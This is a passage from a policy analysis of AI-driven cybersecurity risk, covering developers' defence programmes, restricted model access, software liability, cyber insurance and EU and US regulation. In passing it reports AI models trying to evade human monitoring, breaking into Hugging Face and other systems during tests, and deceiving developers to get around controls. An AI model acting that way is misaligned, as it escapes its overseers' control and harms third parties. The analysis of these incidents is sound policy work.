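*Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls Anthropic both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the main source of the solution. Anthropic's valuation and demand for Claude rose sharply after the company announced Mythos. Shares in security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both Glasswing partners, also rose.

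A company can profit from a danger without having exaggerated it, so these gains don't show why Anthropic acted. The form of its help is better evidence of its motives. About 97 percent of its own commitments are credits, which work like free samples. Once the Glasswing credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview. An organisation that has built its security work around one company's model will probably keep paying for it. But computing time is also the cheapest thing an AI developer can give, so a company with no interest in future sales might also have chosen credits.

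OpenAI's timing is consistent with fear of blame. It announced the $1 billion less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and on the same day as a new model, Astra, that it said could at times try to evade human monitoring. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. But Glasswing began three months before the break-in, so the break-in can't explain it. Anthropic might have feared blame for future attacks instead. Such blame would mostly have threatened its reputation, since Surnow finds the law on developers' liability unsettled, and Anthropic escaped repercussions after hackers used Claude in an espionage campaign in 2025.

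Developers also need permission to sell their best models, in practice if not always in law. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards, for all users. A company is better placed to avoid such an order if it can show officials that defenders have had time to prepare. When OpenAI announced Patch the Planet that month, it mentioned continuing talks with the government about its security work and upcoming models. Anthropic had also been discussing Mythos with officials when it launched Glasswing, and it has said it wants to sell such models widely once its safeguards are good enough.

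A more ordinary reason is that AI developers depend on open-source software themselves. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out that both Google and Anthropic do, so their scanning services aren't necessarily altruistic. In Varian's terms, the two companies are large users with enough at stake to do a best-shot task that benefits everyone. This motive would lead them to scan the components they use, which are often the ones most other companies use too.

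The best evidence of concern for the public is that Anthropic held Mythos back. Surnow thinks that restricting access greatly reduces the company's customer base. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release details. If Mythos were no better, withholding it would have lost Anthropic few sales. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, so Anthropic probably gave up substantial sales.

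Fear of blame or of regulators would explain that sacrifice about as well as concern for strangers would, but a wish to sell more credits does not easily explain it. What a company funds next would better distinguish these motives. Paying maintainers' wages or helping a small water utility install patches sells few tokens. Anthropic's cash donations and OpenAI's payments to researchers are this kind of spending. If they grew as fast as the credits, the case that the companies are motivated by concern for the public would be much stronger.

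### Who is left out, and whether a head start is enough

For the first two months, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer most from such restrictions. Small firms rarely count as critical, may not meet the security requirements for access, and often can't afford the staff to use the model. The cost of the model may be a smaller problem than the cost of staff. A scan that read 200 million tokens and wrote 20 million would cost $7,500 at the Glasswing price, much less than a year's pay for someone to deal with the results.

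Foreign firms also depend on American policy. According to Surnow, the White House has tried to stop them from using Mythos. OpenAI began offering its $1 billion in the United States, though it planned to include partner countries within weeks. Even an eligible organisation may get nothing, since OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither money nor access.

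Organisations without access still benefit when Microsoft or a Linux maintainer fixes a flaw in software they use, but they don't get help with their own programs, passwords and settings. Leaving them out also puts large organisations at risk. NotPetya, for example, reached Maersk through Ukrainian software.

Surnow suggests that AI companies, or a trusted third party, scan small firms' networks without giving the firms direct access to the model. Anthropic has moved partway towards this. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that security companies can build the model into their products, so that a customer can't ask for an exploit but does receive, for example, a suggested patch. Businesses on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also scan their own code with the model.

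Restricting access to a model is meant to give defenders time, and Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents how much a four-month head start would help. In the scenario, four large software companies (Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Google) and three carefully vetted groups that look for software flaws could use an unrestricted model. Everyone else got a version with safeguards. After four months, the developer published the unrestricted model for anyone to download.

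The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would make a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage less likely than if the developer had published the model immediately. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less likely, and some expected only a small effect. Many doubted that four months was enough, because defenders have so much software to protect and would struggle to decide what to fix first. Others objected that attackers could use the published model for years afterwards. This result, like the survey's others, is only a rough guide.

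Glasswing's record partly supports the doubters. In early September, about five months after the launch, Anthropic's dashboard showed only 421 fixes in open-source projects. The survey's four companies would have done better with their own products, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but their customers would still have had to install the patches. If a company finds a flaw on the first day, patches it in two weeks, and it then takes 100 days for half of users to install the patch, as in the older data that Halstead and Righetti cite, about half the machines are still exposed when the four months end. If the company finds the flaw in the third month, most machines are still exposed at that point.

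A longer head start would give owners more time to install patches, but it would also keep the best defensive tools from small and foreign organisations for longer. The head start works only if nobody else gets a similar model in the meantime, and Anthropic expects many companies to develop one soon.

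## What liability, insurance and product rules change

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how much to spend on other people's defences, and they can stop whenever they like. The law and insurance can give a company a reason to fix a flaw even if it lacks goodwill. Courts can make it pay for damage the flaw causes, insurers can charge it more if it is careless, and governments can order it to take precautions.

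Even partial compensation can change a company's decision. In the earlier example, a firm refused a $5 million fix that would have saved it $2 million and other people $8 million. If the victims could recover half of their losses from the firm, the fix would save the firm $6 million on average, so the firm would pay for it.

### Why software makers rarely pay

A software maker's licence usually caps what it owes a customer who sues, often at about what the customer paid. Other victims never agreed to the licence, but courts in the United States and Britain generally don't let people sue for negligence over purely economic loss, meaning lost money without an injury or damage to property. Judges worry that one mistake could otherwise produce almost unlimited claims. Most of the profits that infected companies' customers lost because of NotPetya were probably losses of this kind.

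Suing the owner of the machine that passed on a worm is even harder. A hospital infected with WannaCry would have struggled to show which machine had infected it. Even if it could, that machine's owner could truthfully say that another machine would soon have infected the hospital anyway. The maker of the faulty software is much easier to identify, so a rule that makes the maker pay avoids most of this problem.

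Surnow points out that American law more often puts the cost on the company that attackers broke into. Equifax, a credit agency, failed to install a patch, and thieves took personal data on about 147 million people. Equifax paid between $575 million and $700 million in settlements and had to spend at least $1 billion on better security. The victims could sue because it was public knowledge that the data had been stolen from Equifax.

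### SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

SolarWinds, whose network software carried a Russian backdoor to thousands of customers in 2020, paid $26 million to settle a lawsuit by its shareholders. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and its head of security for misleading investors about its defences. A judge threw out most of that case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Both cases concerned what SolarWinds had told investors, rather than its customers' losses from the attack.

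The security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused a bigger disruption on July 19, 2024, when it sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* gives $5.4 billion as the estimated cost to affected companies. The outage is a useful test of the law, even though it didn't involve a worm, because nobody had to trace the cause.

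Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike outage and says it lost about $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue most of its case against CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). CrowdStrike's lawyers have said its contract caps its liability at less than $10 million, under 2 percent of the loss Delta claims. But Delta alleges gross negligence, and courts often refuse to enforce such caps when they find gross negligence.

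The stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike. A federal judge dismissed their suit in June 2025 because the law that deregulated airlines overrides such state-law claims (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). An appeals panel also ruled against them, and they asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). In September a passenger asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). The airline law wouldn't protect a company whose update shut down a hospital, so the passengers' defeat is weak evidence of how courts would treat other people who have no contract with the software company.

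CrowdStrike's shareholders, citing former employees, alleged that the company had no test plans and no quality assurance team. In January 2026 the same judge dismissed their fraud case but let them try again. They hadn't shown that anyone meant to deceive investors, which fraud requires even if the testing was as poor as they alleged.

Investors reacted to CrowdStrike's outage faster than any court. Its shares fell 32 percent in 11 days, and the company lost $25 billion in value, more than four times the estimated cost to affected companies. This supports the sceptical view that firms already have good reason to be careful. But the shares recovered within about a year, and investors had sold them partly because the crashed computers belonged to CrowdStrike's own customers. A camera maker does not face that pressure when its hijacked cameras harm people who are not its customers.

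### Europe's new liability law

From December 9, 2026, individuals in the EU should find it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by defective software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It also covers cloud services and AI systems, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

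A maker can't escape this liability through its licence. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if it refuses. As long as a maker can still send updates, it is responsible for failing to supply those needed for safety, and its liability isn't reduced if a hacker exploited the flaw. The victim doesn't have to be a customer, so a family that lost its photos to a worm from a neighbour's router could in principle sue the router's maker.

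Companies can't claim, however, and individuals can claim only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Could the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| A worm destroys a household's photos | Yes, if a defective product caused the loss |
| A worm delays a patient's treatment, which makes the illness worse | Possibly, but the patient would have to link the harm to a defect |
| A worm wipes a shipping company's computers | No, because the victim is a company |
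| Hijacked cameras flood an online shop, which loses sales | No, because the loss is purely economic |

Nearly all the damage that researchers measured after NotPetya fell on companies, and they would still have borne most of it under the Directive. Liability to individuals could still protect companies indirectly, because a maker usually writes one patch for everyone. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows because households might bring claims, a shipping company gets the same fix. This helps less with products that mostly businesses use, such as the database software that Slammer attacked.

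Critics of software liability fear that it will slow down fixes, since a company that must pay for a bad update will test it for longer. This problem is less serious under the Directive, because makers can be liable for late updates as well as bad ones. Owners might also stop patching if someone else paid for their losses, so a court can award less when the victim was partly at fault, which could include ignoring an update.

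The Directive exempts open-source software developed outside any business, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's flaws. This gives the company a reason to pay for the kind of review that nobody bought for Log4j.

Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI will probably narrow this defence, because it is hard to argue that a flaw was undiscoverable if a publicly available model can find it in a few hours.

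Each EU country must write the Directive into its own law, but by June 2026 only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland still had no published draft on December 4. Britain's Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is consulting on similar rules and expects to report in late 2027. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposed law on AI liability in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

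### Insurance after NotPetya

Insurance pays victims without first settling who was to blame. It can also prevent damage if insurers charge careless companies more or refuse to cover those that don't take basic precautions. But being insured can make a company less careful.

After NotPetya, the drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, and the food company Mondelez claimed $100 million. Their property policies excluded hostile or warlike acts by governments, and the insurers refused to pay because the worm came from the Russian military. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, reasoning that the exclusion applied only to armed conflict, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Mondelez settled in 2022. Merck settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could rule.

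In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers to write clearer exclusions. Since March 31, 2023, their new or renewed cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An attack like NotPetya might well be excluded. The infected company would then bear its own loss, which would give it more reason to patch but wouldn't cost the software maker anything.

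Insurers fear worms because they can hit every client at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a given year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, they will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. Suppose instead the only danger is a single worm, which has a 1 percent chance each year of infecting all the clients together. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but if the worm strikes, the insurer owes $10 billion, so it needs 50 times the $200 million reserve. If keeping that money available costs 5 percent a year, it adds $500 million a year to what the clients must pay, five times their expected losses.

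Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts insured losses at $3 billion for NotPetya and $60 million for WannaCry. Based on Halstead and Righetti's estimates of total damage, insurance covered about 30 percent of NotPetya's damage and 6 percent of WannaCry's. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, less than in earlier years, and Trout concludes that they price major incidents fairly well. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Merck and Mondelez claimed under property policies, so their losses wouldn't appear in the cyber figures. Trout also acknowledges that cyber insurers stay profitable partly by excluding catastrophes.

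Insurers and their clients fight over large losses even when no government is involved. United Airlines and its cyber insurer sued each other in July 2026 over the CrowdStrike outage, according to *United Airlines, Cyber Insurer Spar Over CrowdStrike Losses* (Patti, 2026). The insurer says third parties have already compensated United in full, Law360 reported in *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

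An insurer that covers many connected companies has a reason to care about contagion that none of them has alone, because persuading one client to patch may save the insurer from paying claims by the others. This puts it in a similar position to the firm that owned eight of the ten machines on a network. If rival insurers cover the neighbours, though, they get part of the benefit for free. Trout makes the same point about fire prevention and cites research finding that monopoly insurers invested more in reducing losses.

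### Whether insurers could regulate AI developers

Trout examines when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. This seems most likely when a few clients each need a very large policy against a rare disaster. That is consistent with studies of environmental insurance, which found that insurance against routine pollution did little good and sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against catastrophes such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them. American nuclear plants buy much of their liability insurance from a single specialist, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases its prices partly on what it finds.

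There are also few frontier AI developers, and a disaster could harm many people who aren't their customers. Existing insurance policies leave most of that risk uninsured because they exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout thinks the largest developers could pay a $20 billion claim, which is about the most insurers could cover. Trout therefore sees limited assets as a smaller problem than the race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy for free.

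Trout doesn't expect developers to buy enough insurance voluntarily, and compares two ways of making it compulsory.

| | Version Trout expects to achieve little | Version Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and companies that use AI | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many harms, including everyday mistakes | Specified catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | At least $2 billion |
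| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Banned |
| Insuring through the developer's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

After talking with insurers, Trout expects a few might offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, for an annual price of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. The market would probably fail much above $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from the developers, who have most of the relevant expertise.

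One objection is that nobody can yet compare how risky different AI developers are. Trout replies that insurers can still require specific precautions, as cyber insurers already do with two-factor login. They can also charge developers more for operating on a larger scale, which may not make them more careful but could discourage them from expanding too fast. Another worry is that private inspectors would replace public ones, leaving governments without their own expertise.

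The plan also depends on liability law. If a worm's victims can't sue the AI developer, the developer's insurer has nothing to pay and little reason to inspect anything. Even if they can sue, courts usually judge negligence by what is normal in the industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry might save money by keeping standards low. This is one reason Trout prefers liability without proof of fault. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but didn't fund the research.

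### Rules for devices and software

Governments can also require a precaution directly, without working out who would otherwise bear the loss. The camera maker in the earlier example earned $2 per camera and had no reason to spend $1 of it on security. If every camera maker must spend that dollar, they can all raise their prices without losing customers to a cheaper, less secure camera.

Since January 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features. A maker can comply by giving each device its own password or by making the owner choose one before first use. Only public officials can enforce the law, so the victims of a hijacked camera can't sue under it. Britain's ban on shared default passwords took effect in April 2024. The same rules require makers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and publish how long they will supply updates. Fines can reach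 £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Mirai relied on factory passwords, so these rules would have kept it out of most new devices. They do less against botnets that exploit software flaws or spread through television boxes sold with unwanted software already installed. Aisuru and Kimwolf each grew to a million devices or more after both laws were in force. People keep old devices for years, and many of the infected ones were probably sold elsewhere, so this growth doesn't show that the laws failed. A better test would compare infection rates for cameras made just before and just after Britain's deadline, and check whether the same change appeared in countries without such a law.

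The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers most commercial hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From December 11, 2027, when its main requirements take effect, makers must sell products with secure default settings and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. The worst violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't cover software used only through a browser, so it would exempt a chatbot on a website but probably not a commercial AI agent that runs on the user's own computer.

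Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report when attackers exploit a flaw in their product or a severe incident affects its security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The duty also covers products already on the market. It doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains, so most flaws that AI models find will never need a report.

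Compulsory reports make harm harder to hide, though they don't compensate anyone. In the earlier example, a precaution was worth only $2 million to a developer because outsiders traced one breach in ten. If compulsory reports raised that to five in ten, the precaution would be worth $10 million. In the EU, makers send their reports to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency rather than to the public, but they must also tell affected users. The reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge whether it makes companies patch faster.

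### What the rules cost

Before the EU adopted the Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government collection of unpatched flaws would attract hackers and spies. The risk is reduced because a national team can delay passing on a report for good security reasons, and because at least one attacker already knows about any exploited flaw. But a leak could still expose the flaws to many more attackers.

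Reporting also takes staff time during an emergency. The EU's system accepts reports only through a web form, so companies can't send them automatically, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). This is a minor nuisance for Microsoft but may be a bigger problem for a company with two engineers.

The Act applies to businesses of every size, which favours large ones. If the tests and documents for a camera cost €50,000, that is 5 cents per camera for a maker that sells a million and €50 for one that sells a thousand. A thousand cameras could also do much less damage than a million, so there is a case for lighter rules for small makers. The Act is slightly more lenient with small firms, which it does not fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. A complete exemption would be risky, however, because a small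 software producer can have an enormous number of users, as xz did.

The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody makes money from. Organisations that support open-source projects used in commercial products will have limited reporting duties from December 2027. Companies that build open-source components into products they sell will have to do most of the work. They might pay maintainers to help, or might just send them more questionnaires.

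Companies can also comply with rules without making their products safer. Britain requires makers to publish how long they will supply updates but sets no minimum, so a maker can comply by announcing a very short period. The EU's five-year rule is stricter, but a maker could still supply poor updates while keeping excellent paperwork. National authorities will enforce the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, and its effect will depend largely on whether they test the products themselves. Simple rules, such as a ban on shared default passwords, are harder to evade because anyone can buy two cameras and compare their passwords.

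### Laws for frontier AI developers

American states have started by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

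California's law might not have required reports of most of the break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026. An incident counts as critical mainly if someone is hurt or killed, or if there is a catastrophe, such as one that does more than $1 billion of damage. It can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face might have met that last condition, but the cases that began with a simple error in setting up a test probably didn't.

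The penalties are small relative to large companies' revenue. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

A law that holds a company to its own published framework also gives the company a reason to promise less, or to promise vaguely, because it is hard for an auditor to show that a developer broke a vague promise. But publication lets customers and reporters compare developers' promises, and a company that promised noticeably less than its rivals would have to explain why.

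New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts start-ups and volunteers. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a smaller company could publish an open-weight model that is as useful to someone writing a worm as a large developer's model.

None of these state laws makes a developer compensate third parties harmed by its models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal law, would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions and place government evaluators inside the companies, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in December 2026. Under such a liability rule, Hugging Face might have been able to claim its losses from OpenAI instead of relying on whatever help OpenAI offered. A developer might not be liable if a criminal used its model to write a worm, because the model would be doing what its user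 intended.

Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for harm it has caused. Each victim that Anthropic found by searching its own records, for example, could have become a claimant. Reporting rules could reduce this problem if they required developers to keep and search records, and if developers would be worse off hiding a breach than admitting it. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
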